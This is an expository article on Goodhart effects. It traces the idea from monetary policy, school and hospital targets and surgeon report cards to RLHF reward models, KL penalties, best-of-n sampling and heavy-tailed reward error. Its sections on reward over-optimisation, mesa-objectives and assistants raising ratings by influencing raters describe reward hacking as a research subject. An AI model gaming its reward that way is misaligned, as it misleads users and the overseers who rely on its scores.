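# Proxy objectives under optimisation pressure, including objectives drawn from human approval

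## Proxies, objectives and optimisation pressure

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is impossible or impractical to measure directly. Schools use exam results as a proxy for learning, central banks have targeted the money supply to control inflation, and developers train AI systems on human ratings because they have no direct measure of a good answer. Most proxies track the goal when people choose them, which is why they are chosen. But when a teacher, a bank or a training algorithm optimises a proxy by selecting whatever raises it, the link between the proxy and the goal often weakens. Sometimes the link reverses, so that the proxy rises while the outcome it stood for gets worse. This is called a Goodhart effect, after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

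The size of the effect depends partly on optimisation pressure, which is how strongly a person or process selects for a high score. A school that loses funding over poor results is under more pressure than one that only publishes them. An algorithm that keeps the best of a thousand candidate answers applies more pressure than one that keeps the better of two.

### Three layers of objective

Suppose a company asks users of its chat assistant to rate the answers and trains the assistant to earn higher ratings. Saying that the assistant "wants" good ratings conflates three different things.

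The intended objective is what the company, its users or society want from the assistant, whether or not anyone can write it down. Presumably they want accurate and useful answers, including unwelcome ones, such as that a business plan will fail. The base objective is the criterion training uses to select one version of the assistant over another. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term, and in this example the base objective is the rating. The rating is itself an imperfect proxy for the intended objective. A user may reward a confident wrong answer because he cannot check it, or mark down a correct one because it annoys him.

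The aim a trained assistant ends up pursuing can differ from the objective it was trained on, because training favours whatever scored well in the situations that came up, and quite different aims can score equally well there. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a program that learns to reach the doors in a maze. If every door in training is red, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards, and the two can be told apart only in a maze with blue doors and other red objects. Similarly, if every well-rated answer in training happened to be long, an assistant that had learned to aim for length would do as well as one that had learned to aim for quality, until it met users who wanted one line and rated accordingly.

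The system may also not pursue anything. Hubinger and colleagues reserve the word "optimizer" for a system that searches through options and scores them against an objective represented inside it, which they call the mesa-objective. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but only its designer did any searching. Likewise, an image classifier has low error because training selected it for low error. In such cases, they call the objective that an observer could infer from the system's behaviour its behavioural objective, and they concede that a bottle cap's is trivial. Whether a given assistant has a mesa-objective depends on its internal workings, and its answers alone are not enough to determine this.

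The gap between the intended objective and the base objective is the outer alignment problem, and the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective is the inner one. In practice, the score helps to tell them apart. If ratings stay high while independent checks find the answers getting worse, the ratings are a faulty measure of quality. If ratings fall when new kinds of users arrive, although the assistant is as competent as before, it has probably learned something other than the base objective. The failure of a proxy under optimisation is mainly an outer problem. *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, a course lecture from the RLHF Book, likewise treats falling quality under a rising training score as a fault of measurement rather than of generalisation.

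### What Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern claimed

Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, made his remark at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which held the conference, identifies his paper "Problems of Monetary Management", published in the 1976 conference volume, as the first reference to the law. He was responding to a policy failure, which he recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted by a central-banking blog. In the early 1970s, central banks adopted targets for the money supply. Each tended to choose the monetary aggregate (one of several definitions of "money") that had so far had the most stable relation to national income in cash terms, and so to inflation. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. The oil shock and the boom and bust of 1973–74 could explain part of the breakdown, but Goodhart was struck that it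 looked worst in the aggregates the banks had chosen.

Goodhart concluded that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The claim is about a relation between two quantities when one is used to control the other. He meant it as a joke, by his own account, and based it on limited observation rather than a theory. He connects it with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so relations estimated under the old policy mislead under the new one. Goodhart regards his own version as somewhat wider because the authorities may change their behaviour too. Once they have announced a target, they have a motive to overlook manipulation and claim success.

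When someone picks the relation that looks most stable out of several, part of its apparent stability will be due to chance and will not last, even if nobody reacts to the target. This would explain why the chosen aggregates lost their advantage over the others, but hardly why they did worse than them. At least four mechanisms can produce a Goodhart effect, and the 1975 sentence does not distinguish between them.

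Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on the evaluation of social programmes, argued more broadly in 1976 that the more an indicator counts in social decisions, the more people will try to corrupt it, and the more it will itself "corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He illustrated both effects with police clearance rates, the share of crimes solved. Officers can inflate the rate by leaving a complaint unrecorded until they have solved it. Pressure to raise the rate can also distort justice, as when a burglar gets a lighter sentence for confessing to a string of unsolved break-ins, some of which he may not have committed. Campbell took this evidence seriously but described most of it as anecdotal.

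Most people now quote Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote that sentence in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article about the auditing of British universities. McIntyre (2000) points out that she was following Keith Hoskin, who had put the idea in similar words in 1996. Her example was the upper-second degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less an employer can learn from it about any of them.

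These are three different claims. Goodhart's is about what happens to a statistical relation when it is used for control, and the word "tend" leaves room for exceptions. Campbell's is a matter of degree, with more use bringing more corruption, and it is the only one that also mentions damage to the activity itself. Strathern's allows no degrees or exceptions, which makes it memorable but also the easiest to refute, since a single target that kept working as a measure would disprove it. Machine learning has largely inherited Strathern's wording. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) opens with that wording under Goodhart's name, but then studies how much damage results from a given amount of pressure, which is closer to Campbell's claim.

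### From comparisons to a reward model

Training produces far too many answers for the company in the example to ask a user to rate each one. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human judgements and fit a model that predicts the rest. Because people differ in how generously they rate, developers commonly ask them to compare two answers to the same prompt and say which is better, instead of rating each answer separately.

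The reward model is a function r that assigns a number to each answer. Gao and colleagues built theirs from GPT-3 language models, with an added output that returns a single score. The usual way to link scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%. Fitting means adjusting the model's parameters to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding a hundred to every score would not change the predictions. The data therefore determine the ranking and spacing of answers to a prompt, but not a zero point. To make their reward models comparable, Gao and colleagues chose a zero point by shifting each model's scores so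 that answers from the language model they started from, which had already learned from human demonstrations, averaged zero.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this reward model to train a language model. Developers start with a base policy, which is usually a language model already trained on examples of good answers. A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its outputs. They give the policy prompts, score its answers with the reward model, and adjust it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No person judges the answers during this last stage. The training objective is therefore two steps removed from the intended one, because the reward model's score is a proxy for approval, and approval is a proxy for quality. More data and larger reward models can narrow the gap between score and approval, but not the gap between approval and quality, since even a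 perfect reward model would predict only approval.

Most versions of RLHF also include a brake. According to Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, the common methods all in essence maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the new policy, π₀ the base policy, and β a number that the developer chooses. The last term, the KL divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one.

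### Measuring the pressure

To compute the KL divergence, draw outputs y from the new policy, note for each how many times more likely it has become than it was under the base policy, take the logarithm, and average:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average over y drawn from π of log( π(y) / π₀(y) ).

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. If the base policy gives each of two answers half the time and the new policy always gives the first, that answer has become twice as likely, and the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. If the new policy always gives an answer that the base policy gave once in a thousand times, the divergence is about 6.9 nats.

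The penalised objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the base policy's probability of each answer by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If one answer scores a point more than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of about 2.7 when β = 1, and about 22,000 when β = 0.1. A smaller β therefore means stronger optimisation pressure, but an answer that the base policy could never give stays impossible at any setting. Developers want the penalty for two reasons. Beirami and colleagues point to the abilities of the original model, which a small divergence largely preserves. *Catastrophic Goodhart* adds that a learned reward always contains some error, and that developers hope staying close to the base model will limit the harm. Whether it does depends on how the errors are distributed, and it can fail when very large errors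 are not rare enough.

Best-of-n is a simpler way to apply optimisation pressure. The system draws n answers from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without any retraining. The resulting divergence from the base policy is given by a well-known formula, log n − (n−1)/n. If u is the share of the base policy's answers that score lower than a given answer, then u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for a single draw. The best of n draws falls below a given u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of this density over the best-of-n distribution gives log n plus (n−1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, which gives the formula.

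| Answers drawn (n) | Divergence by the formula (nats) | Highest possible win rate against one ordinary draw, by proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 90.9% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998% |

The win rates follow from a bound of n/(n+1) that Beirami and colleagues prove. By this measure, almost nothing is left to gain after the first hundred draws, while the divergence keeps growing. Further draws select increasingly rare answers, for which the reward model has little data. Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 comparisons for their experiments, which makes 200,000 answers. On average, only about three of those would rank in the top one in 60,000 for their prompt.

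Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is an upper bound, which much of the literature has missed, and that the true divergence can be far lower. They give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. However many draws one takes, the selected policy can do no more than always give the good output, so the divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also gives the expression as a bound. The bound is close to the true divergence when the same output is unlikely to appear twice among the n draws. If no output has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ. For n = 1,000, this guarantees an error below 0.1 nats if no output has a probability above about one in twenty million. Paragraphs of free text should often meet that condition,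 but one-word answers will not. Gao and colleagues used the formula as an equality for their tests at 1,000 and 60,000 draws, so their figures of roughly 6 and 10 nats are upper bounds.

A second limitation is that KL divergence can rank the pressure within one method but, Gao and colleagues conclude, should not be used to compare two methods. They found that reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than best-of-n for the same effect on both the proxy score and the standard it stood for. A policy can drift a long way in respects that have nothing to do with the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal. The proxy score was a better basis for comparing methods. Nothing comparable exists for a hospital or a police force, where one can at best rank the pressure by the consequences attached to the performance figure.

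### Objectives drawn from people

The assistant's rating can be called a socially derived objective, meaning one built from people's approval, ratings, choices or judgements. A reward model trained on comparisons is another example, as is a feed that ranks posts by clicks. The learner does not have to be a machine, since a child who learns which remarks please adults is also learning from a socially derived objective. The weight of a factory's output is a proxy but not a socially derived one, because the reading on the scales does not depend on anyone's opinion.

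Objectives drawn from human approval are attractive because what people want is a large part of the intended objective, and asking them seems the most direct way to find out. But the people answering have limited time and knowledge, and they like to hear that they are right. An assistant can raise its rating by improving its answer or by influencing the person who rates it. Exam questions can't be influenced in this way, though the person marking the answers might be.

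This leaves three questions that need different evidence. The first is why proxies diverge from their goals under optimisation pressure, and whether they must or only tend to. The second is whether a proxy can be anchored, meaning tied to a correctly identified objective, which assumes that the available data can single out that objective. The third is whether human judgement can serve as the anchor, or whether it is another proxy that diverges under pressure.

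## Targets in schools, hospitals and public services

Governments have long rewarded and punished schools and hospitals based on measured results, and economists have studied a few of these schemes closely enough to explain why scores changed. Scores can rise because the work has improved, or because staff neglect whatever isn't measured, choose easier cases or falsify records. Campbell relied mostly on anecdotes when he warned of such corruption, but later researchers were able to measure it.

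### Falsified test scores in Chicago

Until 1996, Chicago's public schools used the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice exam in reading and mathematics, mainly to tell parents and teachers how a child was doing. Then a new chief executive began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading. A school that failed to improve could lose all its staff. From 1997, pupils in certain grades also needed a minimum score to move up.

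In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for teachers and administrators who had altered answer sheets or supplied answers. They searched every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 8 gave between 1993 and 2000 for two signs of cheating. One was a jump in a class's scores followed by little or no gain the next year, since gains from cheating do not reflect knowledge that pupils retain. The other was an improbable pattern of answers, such as a weak class agreeing on the correct answers to the last and hardest questions. The two signs were almost unrelated in most classrooms, but jumps followed by little or no gain were far more common in the classes with the most suspicious answers. Jacob and Levitt took the excess over the normal trend as their estimate of cheating, which was between 3.4% and 5.6% of classrooms a year, depending on the cut-offs. The true figure is probably higher, because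 when they altered three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class in a trial, their method caught the change only 4% of the time.

Cheating increased in the classes that the new rules threatened. For a class one standard deviation below average, the two policies raised the chance of cheating on a given test by 0.43 and 0.65 percentage points, against a base rate of 1.1%. Stronger classes showed no significant change. The pressure was fairly mild, since the city did not replace the staff of any elementary school on probation in these years, and the promotion rule did not directly affect teachers' pay.

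In spring 2002 the school system let Jacob and Levitt check their method by retesting more than 100 classrooms under supervision, a few weeks after the official exam. The reading results, in the test's score points, were as follows.

| Classrooms | Gain from 2001 to the official 2002 test | Gain from 2001 to the supervised retest |
|---|---|---|
| Large gains, suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Ordinary gains, suspicious answers | 16.6 | 7.8 |
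| Large gains, no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| All Chicago classrooms | 14.3 | not retested |

The classes in the third row kept all of their gain in reading and most of their gain in mathematics, so some of the best scores were genuine. But the retest used the same kind of questions as the exam, so it can't show whether these pupils had learned anything that the exam didn't cover. Jacob and Levitt cite other research in which teachers spent less time on untested subjects and schools placed more pupils in special education.

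### Waiting times in the English health service

From 2001, the Department of Health in England published a yearly star rating for each organisation in the National Health Service (NHS). Each rating combined results on about 50 targets, with a few key targets counting most. Managers with poor results risked public shaming and dismissal. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) called this regime "targets and terror" and compared it with Soviet planning.

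The reported gains were large. The share of emergency department patients who spent more than four hours there fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004, although more people were coming. Ambulance services had been told since 1996 to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some still managed only 40%. Once that target counted heavily towards the star rating, even the worst service reached nearly 70% within a year. The target itself had not changed, so the added pressure was probably responsible. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, offer another comparison. In March 2003, 10%, 16% and 22% of patients waiting for a planned admission in those countries had waited more than a year, compared with close to zero in England.

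Some of the reported improvement was not real. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times, and the recorded times in these cases clustered suspiciously at eight minutes. Services also differed on what counted as life-threatening. Some put fewer than 10% of emergency calls in that category and others more than 50%. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Others met a target for admission to a bed by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

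Patient surveys help to show how much of the reported improvement was real. In 2002–03, 139 of 158 hospital trusts officially saw 90% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients in an independent survey reported being seen that fast. Two years later the official figure was 96% and the survey figure 77%. The official numbers were clearly too high, but if the two surveys are comparable, waits had become shorter for patients as well. The journalist Nicholas Timmins, quoted by Bevan's university, the LSE, later had "no doubt" that the regime worked in England by making managers concentrate on waiting times.

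One major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. According to Bevan and Hood, 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and the true number is probably higher.

### The multitask model

The eye clinic fits a model that the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom had published a decade earlier in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In the model, a worker has several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them well. Holmstrom and Milgrom wanted partly to explain why employers often pay a fixed wage even where good measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentive pay.

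A simplified example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. A teacher spends t₁ hours a week preparing pupils for a test and t₂ hours on what the test leaves out, such as how to build an argument. The school pays a bonus b for each hour's worth of test results. The teacher chooses the hours that maximise

b·t₁ + 6(t₁ + t₂) − ½(t₁² + t₂²) − ½·t₁·t₂.

The first term is the bonus. The second is the teacher's own liking for the work, which is the same for both tasks. The third makes each further hour on a task more tiring than the last, and the fourth makes hours on one task add to the strain of the other. At the best choice, a little more time on either task neither helps nor hurts, which gives two equations:

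b + 6 − t₁ − ½·t₂ = 0 and 6 − t₂ − ½·t₁ = 0.

Solving them gives t₁ = 4 + 4b/3 and t₂ = 4 − 2b/3. With no bonus, the teacher spends four hours on each task. As the bonus rises, the teacher spends more time on the tested task and less on the untested one, even though the teacher likes both equally and nobody has cheated.

Whether this harms pupils depends on how much they benefit from the teaching that the test doesn't measure. Suppose each kind of teaching helps pupils only when combined with the other, so that the benefit is t₁ × t₂.

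| Bonus (b) | Tested hours | Untested hours | Benefit to pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

In the table, test results rise with the bonus, but the benefit to pupils rises a little and then collapses. A small bonus is therefore better for pupils than none, and a large one is much worse. Without the fourth term, the tasks would not compete for the teacher's energy, so untested hours would stay at six whatever the bonus, and the bonus would do no harm. If instead the benefits simply added up and an untested hour was worth more than twice as much as a tested one, even a small bonus would leave pupils worse off, and a fixed wage would make sense however accurate the test was.

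Bevan and Hood interpret the model as showing that measuring more is no easy remedy, since neither a few good measures nor many poor ones will remove the distortion. The example is also much simplified, because the teacher in it cannot fake results or choose which pupils to teach, whereas a surgeon can often choose which patients to operate on.

### Report cards for heart surgeons

In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients had been. But a surgeon who examines a patient can find signs of illness that the data don't include, and can improve the published figures by turning away people who are sicker than their records show. In one survey, 63% of cardiac surgeons said that they had accepted only healthier candidates because of the published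 figures.

Earlier studies had found that deaths after bypass surgery fell in New York, and took this as evidence of better care. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, pointed out that these studies had counted only patients who had the operation. Report cards can change who gets a bypass but have little effect on who arrives at a hospital with a heart attack, so Dranove and colleagues followed elderly heart attack patients throughout the United States from 1987 to 1994, whether or not they had surgery. They compared the change in New York and Pennsylvania with the change in other states.

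Bypass patients in the two states became healthier relative to those elsewhere. Their hospital spending in the year before treatment, a measure of earlier illness, fell by 4% to 5% relative to other states, while heart attack patients as a whole showed no such fall. Surgeons performed more bypasses, but the increase was entirely among patients who had not been in hospital the year before. Among patients who had been, readmissions for heart failure rose by more than two percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. The evidence that deaths rose in this sicker group is weaker, because the increase was significant in only one of the two versions of the analysis. Yet when Dranove and colleagues looked only at people who had the operation, deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point, much as the earlier studies had found.

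A hospital's published surgical death rate can fall while more of its patients die. Suppose a hospital has 100 healthy patients, of whom 1% die with or without surgery, and 100 sick patients, of whom 10% die with surgery and 20% without it. If surgeons operate on 50 of each, 5.5% of surgical patients die, and 16 patients die in all. If they instead operate on 80 healthy patients and 20 sick ones, with no change in their skill, the surgical death rate drops to 2.8%, but total deaths rise to 19.

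Evasion explains only part of the shift. Teaching hospitals took on a growing share of the sicker heart attack patients, which is desirable if those hospitals are better at treating them. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) notes that patients choose hospitals at the same time as surgeons choose patients, which makes the surgeons' part hard to isolate. Dranove and colleagues also caution that they observed at most the first four years of the schemes. Over a longer period, bad surgeons might improve or leave.

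### Health costs as a proxy for need

A proxy can fail even if nobody tries to game it. American hospitals and insurers use algorithms to select patients for programmes that offer specially trained nurses and extra appointments. The designers of one widely used algorithm chose past health spending as a proxy for medical need. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* describes spending as a common benchmark. The choice is understandable because sick people generally cost more to treat and insurers record every payment.

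The American health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, compared an algorithm's risk scores with clinical signs of uncontrolled illness and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. They calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

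This did not require any patient or doctor to change their behaviour. There is also no evidence that the link between cost and need weakened once hospitals began to use the score, so it is doubtful whether this counts as a Goodhart effect in the strict sense. The proxy was biased from the start, though it looked accurate by some measures, and its error did harm when hospitals used it to decide who got help.

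### Proxy failure in biology and markets

In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) describe a pattern they see in these cases and many others, which they call proxy failure. They argue that whenever someone or something rewards or selects on an imperfect measure of a goal, this creates pressure that tends to make the measure worse. They apply this to neuroscience, economics and ecology. A peahen that chooses a mate by his tail is in much the same position as a ministry that judges a hospital by its waiting times. The brain's decision-making machinery also serves as a proxy for evolutionary fitness, and addictive drugs can activate it without benefiting the animal. John and colleagues call failure an inherent risk but stress that it is often only partial.

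*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with replies from other researchers, whose most serious objection is to its language of goals. One commentator calls it misleading to speak of "goals" and "agents" across such different systems. Another argues that the article treats two opposite processes as one, since natural selection merely eliminates what works badly, whereas a manager picks a measure with a purpose in mind. This seems right up to a point. We can ask a minister what a waiting-time target was for, but there is nobody to ask about a peacock's tail, so whether the tail has "failed" depends on the goal a biologist assigns to it. The objection is weaker against the statistical part of the argument, because selecting on an imperfect measure selects partly for its errors, whether or not anyone had a goal in mind.

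### Meeting a target without meeting its purpose

Institutional records are useful because they come from settings where jobs, reputations and patients' lives were at stake, which no laboratory can reproduce. But hardly anyone measures the intended objective separately from the proxy. Bevan and Hood argue that when a hospital reports that it has met its targets, the government cannot tell whether all is well, whether unmeasured care has suffered, whether staff have met the targets in ways that defeat their purpose, or whether staff have manipulated the data.

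An independent check can help show how much of a reported improvement is genuine, but such checks are rare and usually partial. Patient surveys can show how long people waited, but not whether they got the right treatment. One study of treatment found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its adult critical care. The NHS did not systematically audit the data behind the ratings, and the evidence of gaming emerged largely by chance. Bevan and Hood therefore cannot say how much of the improvement was genuine. They suspect that ministers preferred not to look, because an audit might have undermined good news. Their proposals include regular audits of the data, unannounced visits, and some randomness in what inspectors check, so that managers cannot predict which figures will matter.

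## Statistical models of how a proxy and its objective come apart

*Goodhart Taxonomy*, an online essay by the alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant, distinguishes four mechanisms, one of which is gaming of the kind seen in schools and hospitals. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) presents a simple model of each. The regressional effect comes from error in the measure, and the extremal effect from scores outside the previously observed range. The causal effect appears when someone raises the score without its usual cause, and the adversarial effect when someone else exploits the measure for their own ends. Several of these effects often occur together.

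### Selecting on noise

A high score usually reflects both a good option and an error in its favour. Picking the highest score selects for both, so the chosen option tends to be worse than its score suggests. Garrabrant's example of this regressional effect is height in basketball. Height helps, but a random seven-footer would probably play worse than the best player, who was 6′3″ when Garrabrant wrote.

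The size of the effect is easy to derive in the simplest case. Let U = V + X, where U is the proxy score, V the objective and X the error. Suppose that V and X are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and variances a and b. An option with score u and objective v must have an error of u − v, so its relative probability is

exp(−v²/2a) × exp(−(u − v)²/2b).

As a function of v, this is another bell curve, and its peak is also its average. At the peak v/a = (u − v)/b, which gives

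expected V = u × a/(a + b).

If the objective and the error have equal variances, a score of 4 predicts an objective of 2. If the error has three times the variance of the objective, the same score predicts only 1. The multiplier is always positive, so a higher score still predicts a better option. Garrabrant therefore advises people who face only this effect to keep choosing the option with the highest score, but to expect the objective to be lower than the score. A second proxy with an independent error can show how much lower, which is why developers hold back some of their data for testing.

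Decision analysts call this disappointment the optimiser's curse, a term from *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006). The online entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes the paper's example of an analyst who estimates the value of three projects that are all worth exactly zero. Each estimate is right on average, with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the analyst expects a gain of 0.85 and gets nothing. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction replaced some of their other simulated figures but confirmed that the disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart. Errors are then less likely to determine which option has the highest estimate.

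They propose adjusting the estimates by Bayesian methods before acting on them. In the normal case, this means multiplying each score by a/(a + b). The three projects don't differ in true value, so a is zero and the adjusted estimate is zero, which is correct. The adjustment requires some idea of how large the errors are, which is often the hardest part.

### Extreme scores, causes and adversaries

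In the extremal effect, optimisation pushes the proxy out of the range where its relation to the objective held. Garrabrant's example is that people evolved to like sugar when sweet foods were scarce and eating them helped survival, but the same taste makes them ill now that sugar is plentiful.

A proxy and its objective can diverge even without noise. Suppose the objective V depends on the proxy score U as V = U − U²/20, but all observed scores lie between 0 and 2. A straight line fits that range well, since a score of 2 gives an objective of 1.8. Anyone who trusts the line will keep raising the score, but the objective peaks at 5 when the score is 10, returns to zero at 20 and reaches −15 at 30. Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency, because a better model of the same relationship would have predicted the fall. They distinguish it from a change of regime, where the relationship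 itself is different at the extremes. For example, an instrument that measures wind speed may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Garrabrant's remedy for both is to choose an option that scores high but is still close to familiar cases. Penalties on KL divergence apply the same idea to language models.

The causal effect arises when someone raises the score by intervening on it rather than by selecting for it. Basketball players are tall, so selecting players finds tall people, but taking up basketball does not make a child taller. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, this can happen even to someone who understands the relationship perfectly, because the intervention itself changes the relationship. Building enough windmills in one place, for example, slows the wind that made the site attractive. Similarly, a teacher who trains pupils in general exam technique may raise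 their marks on two different tests but make each mark a weaker predictor of the other.

In the adversarial effect, somebody else has a reason to make the proxy misleading. Aspiring professional basketball players may lie about their height. Manheim and Garrabrant tell a possibly untrue story about a colonial government in India that paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. The reward created the motive there, as the star ratings did for English hospital managers. In other cases people already have a motive, and the measure gives them a way to act on it. For example, a lender that approves everyone with a high credit score will attract fraudsters who build up good scores. Garrabrant considers the adversarial effect the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law, and he writes that people understand very little about how to avoid it. Keeping the measure secret may help against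 people, though he doubts that it would work against a much more intelligent adversary.

### Why rare errors matter

Garrabrant calls the regressional effect by far the most benign of the four Goodhart effects. This is true when the noise is normal, because very large errors almost never happen. A standard normal error exceeds 4 about three times in 100,000 and exceeds 8 about six times in ten quadrillion. By contrast, a heavy-tailed error that exceeds any value x above 1 with probability 1/x³ exceeds 4 about 1.6% of the time and 8 about 0.2% of the time.

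Suppose an answer scores 8. If quality and error are both standard normal, the most likely explanation is that each contributed 4 points, because a 4 on both is far more probable than an 8 on one and a 0 on the other. If the error follows the 1/x³ rule instead, the most likely explanation is an error of close to 8 points on an answer of ordinary quality.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−kx) with k above zero, and light-tailed otherwise. When the error is heavy-tailed and the objective is light-tailed, expected quality typically rises with the score at first and then falls back towards the average, because the highest scores are nearly all error. Choosing the top score is then a bad strategy, even though the error is pure noise and nobody has gamed the score.

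Independent error can eliminate all the gain from selecting on a proxy, but it can't make selection worse on average than choosing at random. A better option needs less error in its favour to score above any given threshold, so the options above the threshold are on average at least as good as options in general.

### Unlimited reward at almost no divergence

Heavy-tailed error can defeat the penalty on KL divergence, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves by constructing the offending policy directly.

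Take a base policy whose proxy reward is heavy-tailed, and let p(t) be its probability of scoring above some high threshold t. Now change the policy so that outputs above t occur with total probability c/t, where c is any number smaller than t, and make all other outputs slightly rarer to compensate. The boosted outputs score at least t each, so they add roughly (c/t) × t = c or more to the average reward. The divergence is at most about

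(c/t) × log(1/p(t)).

For a heavy-tailed reward, log(1/p(t)) grows more slowly than any multiple of t. So as the threshold rises, the divergence shrinks towards zero while the gain in reward stays at least about c. Since c can be any number, the gain can be arbitrarily large.

With the 1/t³ tail and c = 10, the numbers are as follows.

| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding t, base policy | Chance of exceeding t, new policy | Gain in average reward | Divergence (nats) |
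|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 14.8 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 15.0 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion billion | 0.001% | 15.0 | 0.0003 |

With the threshold at a million, the new policy behaves like the old one 99,999 times in 100,000, yet its average reward is 15 points higher. If the tail were e^(−t) instead, log(1/p(t)) would equal t, and the divergence would stay close to 10 nats no matter how high the threshold was.

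*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that a light-tailed quantity cannot rise much on average without a corresponding divergence. If the objective is light-tailed, its gain therefore shrinks to zero as the divergence does, even while the proxy reward grows without limit. Another theorem extends the result to language models, which generate text piece by piece and are scored only on the finished text.

The result is much better if the error and the objective are independent and both light-tailed, and the objective has no upper limit. The best policy's expected objective then grows without bound as developers weaken the KL penalty, even though the reward still contains error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* reaches similar conclusions, under slightly stronger assumptions, for a system that accepts any output scoring above a threshold, so the importance of the tails is not specific to KL divergence.

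These theorems show that bad policies exist, but training may never find them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* suggests that with an ordinary penalty on divergence, reward and divergence would more likely both grow, and the objective might grow too. It also suggests that failure is more likely when developers cap the divergence or adjust the penalty to hold it at a target. A bounded reward would prevent the unlimited gain, but it can distort the objective in other ways. For instance, a trading program with capped rewards would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

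Best-of-n sampling is less prone to producing enormous proxy rewards with almost no divergence. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that for a broad class of rewards, including some heavy-tailed ones, the reward from best-of-n grows no faster than a power of log n. Its divergence also grows roughly as log n, so the reward cannot grow large while divergence stays near zero. However, best-of-n selects ever higher scores as n increases, and if the proxy's error is heavy-tailed and independent of the objective, the expected objective can still fall back to its starting level.

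### A test of two reward models

*Catastrophic Goodhart* examines whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors, using two open models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, called Starling, with 7 billion. The models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (words or parts of words), and Starling also scored 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The rewards looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, except that Starling's results on random tokens were ambiguous.

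Because sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they also used a search algorithm to look for text that Starling would score highly. The best text it found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model's own output, but the chat model would almost never have written it. A policy that produced this text 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points of reward at a divergence of more than 13 nats, whereas the theorem describes unlimited gains at little divergence.

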